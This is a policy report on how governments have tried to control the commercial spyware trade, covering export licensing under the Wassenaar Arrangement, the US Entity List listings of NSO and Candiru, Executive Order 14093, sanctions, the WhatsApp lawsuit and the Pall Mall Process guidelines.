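# Government controls on commercial spyware and what they show for AI that can hack

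## Commercial spyware and the first attempt to control its export

Commercial spyware is software that private companies sell, mostly to governments, and that secretly takes data from a phone or computer. The best-known product is Pegasus, made by NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010. At least eighty countries have bought spyware from a commercial vendor, according to *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a 2024 market study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Fourteen of the European Union's twenty-seven members have bought from NSO. Governments first tried to restrain the trade through export licensing, beginning in 2013. The United States did not put spyware vendors on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until 2021, and the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative on voluntary rules, followed in 2024.

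### From a software flaw to a government customer

Spyware depends on mistakes in other companies' software. Every phone's operating system contains flaws, called vulnerabilities, that its maker has not found or fixed, and a few let an outsider run instructions on the device. An exploit is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. It is called a "zero-day" when the maker does not know about the flaw and so has no patch for it. Getting into a modern phone usually takes several exploits in a row.

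Some exploits need the target to tap a link. The most valuable ones are "zero-click" and need nothing from the target. In 2021 NSO was using a zero-click, zero-day exploit to put Pegasus on iPhones. *Sweet QuaDreams* (2023), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes QuaDream, a smaller Israeli vendor that appears to have had a separate zero-click exploit for the same version of the iPhone's software that year. If so, a patch for one exploit would not necessarily have blocked the other.

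Once the exploit has run, it installs the spyware. Microsoft gave Citizen Lab two samples of QuaDream's code. The first was a small program that collected basic facts about the phone and downloaded more software. The second could record calls, listen through the microphone, take pictures with either camera, track the phone's location and search its databases. It could also generate login codes for the owner's iCloud account that were valid on future dates, which Citizen Lab suspects was a way to keep copying data from the account. It removed many of its own traces. The spyware sends what it collects over the internet to a server, where the government customer can read it. Pegasus is the same kind of product.

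### Why governments buy, and what some of them did

Police and intelligence agencies used to get most intercepted communications from telephone companies. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the demand for spyware to the spread of messaging services with end-to-end encryption, which prevents network operators from handing over readable messages. Spyware gets around the encryption by reading messages on the phone itself. Most states cannot build such tools, and even rich states buy some of the ones they use.

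The abuses came to light soon after the Arab Spring of 2011. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) reviews the early cases. In 2013 researchers found evidence that the governments of Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar were using FinFisher, a Gamma International product. Gamma denied at the time that the software was from its FinFisher line. Ethiopia used FinFisher and spyware from the Italian firm Hacking Team against journalists and opposition members living abroad. The United Arab Emirates used both against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, who is now serving a fifteen-year sentence. In 2021 a Paris court indicted four executives of the French firm Amesys for complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt; they deny the charges. That year journalists reported that governments had used Pegasus against dozens of reporters and human rights activists, and a European Parliament inquiry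 later found that governments inside the EU had abused spyware.

This record is one-sided, as the Atlantic Council concedes. Successful police work with spyware stays secret, and few governments have tried to show the tools' benefits. But governments chose this secrecy, and it doesn't weaken the evidence about the journalists.

### The supply chain

Many companies and individuals help make and sell a product like Pegasus. Specialists look for flaws, write exploits and sell them to vendors that don't have enough of their own. Hacking Team was short of exploits, as a 2015 leak of its internal files showed. The vendor builds the spyware and the system for running it, and resellers and brokers find customers. When Bangladesh bought from the makers of the Predator spyware in 2021, the sale went through a reseller called Passitora and then a broker called Toru Group, according to Tech Policy Press'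 *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*. Holding companies and investors, often in other countries, own or fund the vendor. NSO has had subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus, a branch in Luxembourg, and past or present investors in Britain and the United States.

For a regulator this raises an awkward question, namely which of these companies is the exporter.

### Export licences and the meaning of dual-use

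Under export licensing, a government publishes a list of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to send abroad. The licence application identifies the item, the buyer, the end user and the intended use. Officials can refuse it, or approve it with conditions on what the customer may do. Many countries also have a "catch-all" rule, which lets them require a licence for an unlisted item if the customer or the use looks dangerous.

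Some export control lists cover weapons, and others cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as strong encryption. Spyware is classed as dual-use but fits the category poorly. Bromley and Maletta prefer to call it "single-use" because its makers design it solely for police and intelligence agencies, and civilians have no use for it. The techniques inside it do have civilian uses, and most of the problems that followed came from them.

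The main international export control list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 participating states, including Russia and the United States. The states add items by consensus. The arrangement is not legally binding, so a new entry takes effect in a state only once that state writes it into national law, and each state decides which licences to grant.

### The 2013 controls and the researchers' revolt

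In December 2013, after the Arab Spring revelations and a campaign by human rights groups, the Wassenaar states added two kinds of surveillance technology to the dual-use list. One was equipment for monitoring internet traffic across a whole network, which hardly anyone objected to. The other concerned "intrusion software", defined as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections, in order to extract or change data. The licence requirement applied to systems that generate, control or deliver such software.

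Security researchers thought that definition covered their own work. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their networks and report the weak points, use tools that defeat protections and avoid detection. Someone who discovers a flaw may write an exploit to prove the flaw is real and send the exploit to the manufacturer. On a broad reading, sending it across a border would require a licence, and the flaw would remain unfixed while officials considered the application.

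*Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare, describes how the objection delayed and narrowed the controls in the United States. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply them in 2015. Technology companies, researchers and non-profit groups attacked the rule as far too broad, and within the year the government dropped it and set out to renegotiate the Wassenaar text. Amendments in 2016 and 2017 exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The United States added the amended controls to its regulations in 2021, eight years after the original decision, with a licence exception for legitimate security work.

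The amendments do not expressly exempt penetration-testing tools or exploits, and Bromley and Maletta see signs that some governments now use the intrusion-software entry to require export licences for advanced versions of both. Whether that is overreach depends on the tool, because some need little change to become weapons.

The EU had far less difficulty and put the 2013 items on its own list fairly quickly. The debate there was about how much weight human rights should have in licensing decisions. A new regulation in 2021 directed member states to consider the risk of repression, required an annual public report, and created a catch-all power to control unlisted surveillance tools. Governments have made little use of that power. By October 2024 only five member states had introduced automatic licence requirements under it, and Bromley and Maletta found no report of any government invoking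 it against a particular exporter.

### What the European figures contain

The EU's reports give the best public evidence of what licensing does. Bromley and Maletta collected the numbers for 2015 to 2022. The first three columns below show the number of licences, except in 2022, when they show the number of applications. The last column shows refusals for all types of surveillance tool combined.

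| Year | Mobile phone interception | Internet network surveillance | Intrusion software | Denials, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 98 | 10 | 7 | no data |
| 2016 | 111 | 3 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 168 | 8 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 127 | 20 | 13 | no data |
| 2019 | 31 | 5 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 96 | 1 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 216 (applications) | 16 (applications) | 20 (applications) | 37 |

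Officials refused many sales in some years, so licensing was probably not a rubber stamp. In 2019 they issued 81 denials and 44 licences across the three categories. The 2017 figures are broken down by type, and for intrusion software they show 13 denials and 16 licences, meaning officials refused close to half the time.

It is much harder to say how much the refusals achieved. An intrusion-software licence might cover spyware for a secret police force or a testing tool for a bank, and the totals do not distinguish the two. Only fourteen member states supplied data on surveillance exports for 2022. In January 2024 the European Commission issued guidelines telling governments to list the items and the destinations separately. Human Rights Watch says this made matters worse, because nobody can match a tool to a country. The Commission says so few companies export these items that a combined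 table could identify them.

The export licences that outsiders have seen are not reassuring. Leaked Bulgarian documents show that Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with NSO, obtained a licence covering a phone-tracking system for Azerbaijan's Foreign Intelligence Service. The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression* points out that the licence was valid until December 2023, a period that included Azerbaijan's offensive in Nagorno-Karabakh. The exporter did not evade the controls in this case, because the government approved its application.

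### The limits of licensing

Korzak considers several of the weaknesses built in. The Wassenaar entries cover a small part of the spyware trade, they bind only the states that take part, and those states apply them unevenly. Israel does not take part but has adopted similar controls in its own law, with weaker terms for intrusion software.

Bromley and Maletta count at least 64 states that apply the Wassenaar dual-use list, including 22 non-participants, and find that these states are home to 95 per cent of the companies making surveillance tools. Israel, one of the 22, has eleven of the 43 spyware manufacturers they identified, more than any other country. The list therefore covers nearly the whole industry on paper, but the manufacturers in Israel work under a looser version of it.

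Bromley and Maletta also point out that an export licence governs only the transfer of spyware across a border, not how a company develops it or what a government does with spyware made at home. With software, it can even be unclear whether a transfer has taken place. A vendor can keep the program on its own servers and let the customer use it remotely without downloading anything, and states have not settled how export rules apply in that case.

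They still judge that export controls, together with sanctions, have produced significant results. Licensing creates records of who sells what to whom, and it lets prosecutors bring cases against companies that don't apply for a license. Some firms stayed and complied, and one European producer of network surveillance systems said that being subject to controls brought it political support from its government. FinFisher's makers, however, reportedly moved their intrusion work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

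### The 2024 market map

Measuring how common such moves are requires knowing who is in the market. The Atlantic Council researchers started with the most publicized vendors, drawing on Amnesty International, Citizen Lab, the Carnegie Endowment and the press. They then searched company registries and commercial databases for connected firms and people. A vendor qualified if it advertised spyware, if journalists or civil society researchers had described it as selling spyware, or if court records or leaks showed that it did. Each entry needed at least two open sources.

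The dataset covers 1992 to 2023 and contains 435 entities in 42 countries: 49 vendors, 20 suppliers, 36 subsidiaries, 24 partner firms, 32 holding companies, 95 investors and 179 individuals. The clusters around Israeli vendors make up 43.9 per cent of the entities, those around Italian vendors 13.6 per cent and those around Indian vendors 7.8 per cent.

The Atlantic Council's study describes its map as a sample. The search started from famous companies, so it tended to find firms connected to them, and it missed firms that never registered or were never caught. Early versions leaned heavily towards Israel because press coverage did. SIPRI's separate count also puts over half of spyware manufacturers in Israel, Italy and India. This gives the map some support, although SIPRI used the Atlantic Council's study as one of its sources. The map has no data on how customers used the spyware and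 no reliable figure for the market's size.

The study is much more informative about corporate behaviour. Candiru, another Israeli vendor, changed its name four times in nine years. Several vendors had built networks of subsidiaries, branches and partners across borders. The study calls this "jurisdiction hopping", which means setting up or moving abroad in a way that can put a company beyond one country's restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) had already observed companies opening offices in EU member states with a reputation for weak enforcement, and gave NSO's subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus as an example.

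### QuaDream and InReach

QuaDream is the best-documented case because its partners had a dispute over money. Two of its three founders had worked at NSO. In July 2017 QuaDream signed an agreement with InReach, which was incorporated in Cyprus that September. QuaDream later told a Cypriot court that InReach existed solely to promote QuaDream's products outside Israel. QuaDream was to get 92 per cent of the revenue from those sales and InReach 8 per cent.

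The Cypriot register lists InReach's sole owner as another local company, Cycotech, whose only shareholder was an Israeli businessman living in the United States. On paper, InReach and QuaDream, the developer in Israel, had separate owners, even though nearly all the money was meant to go to QuaDream. The payments stopped in 2019. QuaDream went to court the next year, claiming about $6.1 million, and won an order freezing InReach's assets.

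Citizen Lab says that QuaDream's partnership with InReach "may have been designed" to escape export controls. The evidence for this is circumstantial. It consists of the ownership structure and a July 2017 Facebook post in which a QuaDream shareholder, who later became InReach's finance manager, asked for an expert on "indirect" exporting. Tech Policy Press states flatly that InReach served to bypass the EU's controls, which is more than the court file supports. A company in Cyprus is subject to the EU's export rules, but the EU does not require a licence to send these items from one member state to another.

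Citizen Lab's internet scans pointed to QuaDream systems operating from ten countries. Four were EU members (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania), and the others included Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. Nothing published shows which of these customers, if any, bought through InReach. The researchers also identified at least five victims, among them journalists, opposition politicians and a non-profit worker. Days after Citizen Lab and Microsoft published their findings in April 2023, reports emerged that QuaDream was shutting down, but it was still on Israel's company register in 2024.

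## The US trade blacklisting of 2021 and the purchasing order of 2023

NSO exports Pegasus from Israel, so Israel decided whether to license those exports. The United States had no say over NSO's customers, but it controlled what American companies could send to NSO. In November 2021 it restricted what they could send by adding NSO and three other firms to the Entity List. In March 2023 President Biden restricted which spyware federal agencies could use.

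### How the Entity List works

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and individuals. Anyone supplying them with certain US-controlled goods, software or technology needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on dual-use items for the Commerce Department, first published the list in 1997. It originally named buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The government later added broader grounds for listing, including the one it used for NSO.

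To list a firm, officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or that there is a significant risk it will be. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction. The activities need not involve American products, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). Officials could therefore list NSO for what foreign governments did with software written in Israel.

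The End-User Review Committee decides which firms to list. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a firm by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep a firm on the list. A listed firm can request removal in writing. The committee has 30 days to review the request, and its answer is final. The government does not have to invite public comment before listing a firm.

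The consequences vary from firm to firm, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) set the strictest terms for NSO and the three others. Suppliers need a licence for every item subject to US export regulations, including ordinary computers as well as sensitive technology. The requirement also applies to anyone in a third country passing on a US-controlled item to these firms. None of the usual licence exceptions apply, and officials review applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise.

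Listing does not freeze a firm's assets or stop it selling its products. Banks may transfer its money unless the payment is connected to an unlawful export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, American companies may even buy from a listed firm, though they should check that any US-origin items it offers reached it legally. Under the November 2025 guidance, the licence requirement did not automatically extend to a listed firm's parent, subsidiaries or sister companies, unless they acted as a front for it. This is a large gap because spyware firms often move between jurisdictions.

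Omri Lavie, one of NSO's founders, made light of the listing on an Israeli podcast after the 2024 US election. In remarks reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group allegedly pushes for comeback under Trump administration*, he called it "definitely not a barrier for us to sell in the US" and said its only effect was to make American companies ask permission to sell to NSO. He was right that the listing does not legally bar NSO from selling in the US, but he left out that the US government normally denies those companies' requests.

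### The stated grounds, and NSO's reply

Commerce gave different reasons for the two pairs of firms it listed in November 2021. It listed NSO and Candiru because they had developed spyware and supplied it to foreign governments, which used it to "maliciously target" officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), added that the tools had let authoritarian governments pursue dissidents abroad.

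The other two firms were Positive Technologies of Moscow and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy (COSEINC) of Singapore. Commerce listed them for trafficking in exploits used to break into information systems. It made no claim about their customers or those customers' targets, so trading in spyware components was enough to get a firm listed.

Listing companies from friendly countries was unusual. Lawfare observed at the time that few Israeli or Singaporean entities were on the list and that Washington had reportedly warned the Israeli government beforehand. Candiru's entry included seven aliases, including Saito Tech, its current name. The restrictions apply to every name in an entry, so Candiru could not avoid them by going back to an old one. In 2023 Commerce added companies from the Intellexa and Cytrox group, which makes the Predator spyware.

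NSO has never accepted the grounds for its blacklisting. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that people who appear to be close to the company have called the listing "entirely political". They say the company was listed because Israel used an effective tool against Palestinian terrorism, and they complain that Biden's officials "never explained" the decision. NSO also says that it does not know whom its customers target and that it ends contracts when it learns of abuse.

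Commerce published a reason for the 2021 blacklisting but named no customer, victim or incident, so the complaint that it gave no explanation is partly right. Outsiders have to rely on the hundreds of cases that journalists and groups such as Citizen Lab have documented.

### Executive Order 14093

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) deals with the US government as a buyer of spyware. It applies to federal police, military and intelligence agencies, and to spyware from both American and foreign companies. The order covers only complete spyware suites, so it seems not to apply to a single exploit.

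Agencies may not make "operational use" of such a product if they determine that it poses either of two kinds of significant risk. The first is a counterintelligence or security risk to the US government. A product can pose this risk if a foreign government or person has used it to get into the computers of the US government or its staff. It can also do so if its vendor keeps or uses, without authorisation, data that the spyware collected, discloses non-public information about the US government, or is under the control of a foreign government that spies on the United States.

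The other is a risk of improper use abroad. Agencies look at whether a foreign government has used the vendor's spyware to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents, or to track Americans without proper legal safeguards. They also look at whether the vendor sells to governments that, according to credible reports in the State Department's annual human rights reviews, engage in systematic repression. Misuse of one product counts against everything else the vendor makes. An agency cannot avoid the test by buying through a reseller or broker, because the rules treat them the same as the developer.

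None of these facts automatically leads to a ban. Agencies must also consider whether the vendor knew or should have known about the problem, and whether it did anything to remove the problem, for instance by cancelling a customer's contract. If an agency decides to go ahead, a senior official, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security or the director of the CIA, must certify that the spyware poses neither kind of significant risk. The agency must then notify the president's national security adviser and wait seven days, unless the adviser gives clearance sooner.

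Agencies may still use any spyware for testing, research, cybersecurity, developing countermeasures, and criminal investigations into the spyware trade. A senior official can also waive the ban for up to a year in "extraordinary circumstances" when there is no feasible alternative. In *Spy Games* (2023), the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out two larger omissions. Federal agencies can use spyware that the government makes itself, and the order does not mention state and local police.

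The restriction on purchases was meant to reach vendors that export licensing had not. Spyware companies badly want the United States as a customer. The FBI secretly obtained Pegasus in 2019 for limited testing and seriously considered using it, and NSO's present chairman has promised to recruit American police forces as clients. A vendor that hopes for federal contracts has a reason to turn down a repressive government, or to drop one it already serves. The incentive is weak for companies with no realistic chance of selling to the federal government, and some of the worst offenders are among them.

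### Paragon's contract with the immigration agency

Paragon Solutions, an Israeli vendor, sought American customers from the start. In 2019, while it was still developing its spyware, Graphite, it hired a Washington consultancy to advise on its American and European strategy and to help write its ethical commitments. In 2024 it signed a $2 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and officials soon paused the work to check whether it complied with the 2023 purchasing order. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports in *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* that the contract was active again in 2025, for use in drug trafficking cases.

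In early 2025, between the pause and the restart, a scandal broke in Italy over the use of Graphite against journalists and activists. Such misuse is one factor agencies have to consider. But Paragon cut ties with its Italian customers, and that kind of response counts in a vendor's favour, so the restart did not necessarily break the rules. Outsiders can do little to check, because agencies work from a classified assessment by the Director of National Intelligence and send their own reports to the national security adviser.

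The order still appears to be in force. In March 2026, Panagiotopoulos cited reports that the Trump White House did not plan to rescind it, but he found the administration's wider policy on spyware unclear.

### Sanctions and visa bans

The Biden administration also imposed visa restrictions and Treasury sanctions on people and companies connected to spyware. Sanctions are harsher than the Entity List because they freeze property under US jurisdiction and generally prohibit Americans from doing business with the target. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned the Intellexa Consortium over the use of its Predator spyware to spy on US officials, journalists and policy experts.

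In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, which angered Senate Democrats. The decision did not affect the Intellexa companies' separate Entity List entries, but it showed vendors that a later administration can undo such sanctions quite easily. Removing a company from the Entity List requires at least the agreement of every department on the committee.

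### NSO after the listing

NSO lost money for years after the US blacklisted it in November 2021. The listing reportedly posed a serious threat to its finances, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Biden Administration Should Continue Rebuffing NSO Group's Latest Lobbying Efforts*. But NSO also owed lenders about $500 million, borrowed to buy back shares from a private equity fund, and the revelations about Pegasus in the summer of 2021 had already damaged its reputation. Nobody has published accounts that show how much each of these contributed to the losses.

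After a restructuring, the lenders transferred ownership to Lavie, who from March 2023 held the shares through a company in Luxembourg. People familiar with the business told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that he brought NSO close to break-even and even to a slight profit. If they are right, NSO recovered while every restriction from 2021 was still in place. Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* also describes a later takeover by American investors led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer who had tried and failed to buy the company in 2023. In October 2025, NSO confirmed that an American group had invested tens of millions of dollars and taken control.

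The new owners appointed David Friedman as chairman. He had been US ambassador to Israel and, earlier, Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer. Friedman complained that "political restrictions" had damaged the business (Kahana, 2025, *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president*), which is hard to reconcile with Lavie's account of the listing as a formality. Both men had a motive, since Lavie was playing down a problem at a company he owned and Friedman was arguing for the listing to be removed.

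NSO's lobbying is better evidence that the listing hurt the company. It paid lobbyists at least $7.6 million between 2020 and 2024 and at least $190,000 more in 2025, although some of the money went toward aims other than fighting the listing. Its representatives tried to get the listing onto the agenda for Biden's July 2022 meeting with Israel's prime minister. In 2025, lobbyists asked to meet National Security Council officials, who turned them away because the company "was not forthcoming" about its motives.

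None of these efforts had got either firm off the Entity List by the middle of 2026. Candiru was still listed at the end of April, and in June The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) described NSO as blacklisted. Also in June, Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that the government had not updated the list since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade. These are the latest public indications of where the two firms stand.

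NSO might also escape the Entity List's restrictions by becoming an American business. The list covers only foreign parties, and Panagiotopoulos suggests that a new US corporate structure could make NSO's entry redundant. A change of shareholders would not be enough, because the entry names the company in Israel, whoever owns it. NSO would have to move the business itself into an American company, and the executive order would still apply, because it covers domestic vendors too.

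### WhatsApp's lawsuit

NSO also faced a US lawsuit from WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, after NSO's customers targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp users in 2019. In 2025 a jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the sum excessive, cut the damages to about $4 million, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

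The verdict came too late to explain NSO's losses in the first years after 2021, although the company was paying lawyers throughout. The listing makes it harder for NSO to buy American technology but doesn't prohibit it from hacking phones, whereas the injunction forbids one way of hacking them and doesn't affect NSO's suppliers. Because NSO's product depends on getting into phones through popular apps, the injunction could matter more in the long run if a court can enforce it.

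Enforcement has already proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Meta alleged that it had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick WhatsApp users into opening malicious links. The evidence came from one Meta security engineer, who had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. Meta withheld how he found them because spyware vendors could use the details to avoid detection.

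Hamilton refused the request in October. She ruled that WhatsApp had not supplied "clear and convincing evidence" and had taken "a calculated risk" in limiting the detail. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now warned that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing security information. The ruling does not clear NSO of the alleged attacks, because it leaves the facts undecided. It also means that a platform may have to reveal some of its defences to enforce a judgment it has already won.

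The lawsuit produced information that the government's measures had not. Court documents suggest that NSO, rather than its customers, operated Pegasus, which would weaken its claim not to know the targets. On 3 December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had access to Pegasus data, as prosecutors charged nine people in Poland's surveillance inquiry. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, notes that NSO has long denied any such role. If Tusk is right and NSO kept or used the data without its customer's permission, that would be one of the security risks that require federal agencies to consider rejecting a vendor.

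### American money in the market

The Atlantic Council's 2025 update to its market map gives a rough view of the industry after three years of American pressure. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) lists 561 entities in 46 countries, up from 435 in 42. Of the 130 entities added, four were vendors, and 43 were established in 2024. The rest were older entities that the researchers had missed the first time, so much of the increase reflects better searching.

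The map is also a poor way to detect decline. The researchers counted a company as active if they found no sign of activity in 2024 but also no record that it had closed, so a vendor that had quietly stopped trading would still be included. The map shows that the industry survived, but it can't show whether the listings made it smaller than it would otherwise have been.

The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31, which made the United States the largest source of investors in the sample, ahead of Israel with 26 and Italy with 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. These counts do not show how much money was invested. In one of the deals, AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, bought Paragon in late 2024. In April 2025 another American firm, Integrity Partners, acquired Candiru for $30 million, more than three years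 after Commerce had listed it.

The Entity List restricts what people may send to a company but does not stop them from investing in it. The Candiru deal, which Graham and colleagues call an "enforcement gap", therefore shows a gap in the law, not in its enforcement. To close it, the government would need a rule on outbound investment or sanctions on the vendor.

Lawfare's *Good News* argues that American investment gives Washington a chance to exert more control over the industry, and that spyware is not inherently bad when governments use it lawfully. American courts and regulators can reach American owners more easily than a holding company in Luxembourg. But this opportunity matters little unless the government uses it, and both Candiru and NSO were trying to get American restrictions lifted when their new owners acquired them.

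Resellers are another weak point. Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers and brokers in Mexico alone, where such firms have operated since at least 2011. Official documents show that intermediaries there sold Pegasus to government buyers, and some appear to have written misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO's name. A supplier who checks a Mexican reseller against the Entity List will find no match unless Commerce has listed that reseller too.

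## Voluntary international rules under the Pall Mall Process

The American measures of 2021 and 2023 dealt with named vendors and the government's own purchases. In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of conferences and negotiations on common standards for the whole trade in hacking tools. Technology companies, academics and campaign groups take part alongside governments. The Carnegie Endowment observed that year that this effort and Washington's pursued the same goal separately. The process has produced a declaration in 2024, a code of practice for states in 2025 and guidelines for companies in November 2026, none of which is legally binding.

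### The London declaration

The founding conference met at Lancaster House in London on 6 February 2024 and issued a declaration, which the British government has published as *The Pall Mall Process* (2025). The declaration addresses "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities" (CCICs), a term that covers spyware, exploits, hackers for hire, and companies that break into computers for a customer and hand over what they find. The working definitions leave out security testing done with the owner's consent and "bug bounties", rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws. Researchers had feared that the 2013 Wassenaar controls would restrict this kind of work.

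The declaration introduced four principles, or "pillars", that the later texts build on. Accountability means that states and companies should act lawfully and face consequences if they do not. Precision means developing and using the tools in ways that avoid illegal or unintended harm. Oversight means that vendors and users should check that they are acting lawfully, and may apply tests such as necessity and proportionality. Transparency means that companies and their customers should understand their own supply chains. It does not require them to inform the public.

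The participants regard many of these tools as legitimate, so they did not propose a ban. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since called the tools "an essential part of many countries' toolkits" against serious crime and security threats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. A ban on spyware alone would also have missed much of the trade. Elina Castillo Jimenéz of Amnesty International's Security Lab told CyberScoop that spyware was the "catalyst" for a process that covers more than spyware. For example, The Record reported from the second conference that participants worry the market rewards people for hoarding software flaws instead of getting them fixed.

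Rules about conduct can apply to a broker, reseller or investor as well as to the company that makes the product. But these rules depend on a line between responsible and irresponsible use, and in London the participants promised only to "explore" where it lies. Lawfare complained at the time that the declaration contained "absolutely no commitment to actually do anything". It also noted that the supporters included Greece and Poland, whose governments faced accusations of using spyware for political advantage.

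### What states promised in the Code

The second conference, in Paris in April 2025, produced *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). It sets out 47 practices, grouped under the four pillars, for governments to apply within their own laws.

As regulators, states should have rules and oversight for the development, trade and use of CCICs. They should identify ways to penalise people and companies involved in irresponsible use, such as prosecutions, financial restrictions or travel bans. Other provisions deal with redress for victims and with government hackers who might later sell their skills. States should also look for ways to share good practice, to discourage irresponsible companies from moving between jurisdictions to avoid regulation, which the Code calls "strategic relocation".

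The Code says states should weigh the risk of internal repression and serious human rights abuses before licensing an export. Each licence should cover a specific end user and a defined lawful purpose. Bulgaria's licence for a phone-tracking system for Azerbaijan's intelligence service also had a specific end user, so much depends on how seriously officials weigh the risk of repression. The Code also says export controls should not impose "undue market restrictions" on other states or hinder legitimate security work.

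Under the voluntary rules, governments buying spyware should assess a vendor's respect for the law and human rights, and should consider denying public contracts to vendors that fall short. Executive Order 14093 had already set a similar test for US federal agencies. Governments should use the tools only where necessary for lawful purposes and should record who authorised each operation. A court, a legislature or another independent body should be able to review the operation.

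The wording is often weak. Seventeen of the 47 practices commit a state only to "exploring" opportunities to act, including the one on excluding bad vendors from government contracts. The accountability pillar is also softer in the Paris Code than in the London declaration. The declaration called for action to hold states accountable when they breach human rights law, while the Code refers to promoting adherence and addressing "irresponsible activity".

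Twenty-one governments supported the Code at its launch, according to the joint communiqué on the French Foreign Ministry's website. By late April 2025, the official list had grown to 25, including the United States. The British government's update log for *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* shows that Latvia was added after that and Belgium in October, bringing the total to 27. A month later, the British notice *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices* (2025) put the figure at "over 27", but the log shows no further names.

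Eight of the 26 states on the London list have not signed the Code: Australia, Canada, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Malaysia, New Zealand, Norway and Singapore. Cyprus matters despite its size because NSO and QuaDream's partner InReach both had companies there. Bulgaria, where NSO also had a subsidiary, has not signed either. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) points out that Israel and India, home to many of the vendors, take no part in the process. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that Spain's absence was "striking".

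### The guidelines for companies and investors

Persuading companies to cooperate looked harder. Days after the Paris conference, *Spyware reform led by France and UK advances* (Martin, 2025) reported that participants were concerned the market might not accept the rules. Britain and France ran a consultation on company practice from 20 November to 22 December 2025 and received 68 responses, 27 of them from private industry. A summary that Panagiotopoulos saw described checks on customers and supply chains, and information about who really owns a company, as central to good practice, but found that firms applied these measures unevenly.

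The third conference adopted the resulting guidelines on 11 November 2026. They apply to businesses that develop, sell or finance CCICs. Their four headings are compliance with regulations and norms, due diligence, risk management and monitoring of compliance (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

Legal compliance includes following export controls, and due diligence involves vetting customers. To manage risk, a company should have a process for assessing it and build in technical access controls, such as encryption. It should also track who can use its tools and maintain systems for monitoring and reporting abuse. A vendor that did all this would find it harder to claim, as NSO does, that it does not know whom its customers target.

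Under the guidelines, companies should halt sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, so they need not wait for proof that a customer has hacked a journalist, according to Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. Ending support could hurt a customer that already has the software, because phone makers keep patching flaws and spyware needs new exploits to keep working. The guidelines are more tentative about victims of human rights abuses, for whom companies should "consider" remedies.

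The guidelines cover financiers, which addresses a weakness in the American measures, since the Entity List did not stop a US firm from buying Candiru. But investors can ignore the guidelines without breaking any law.

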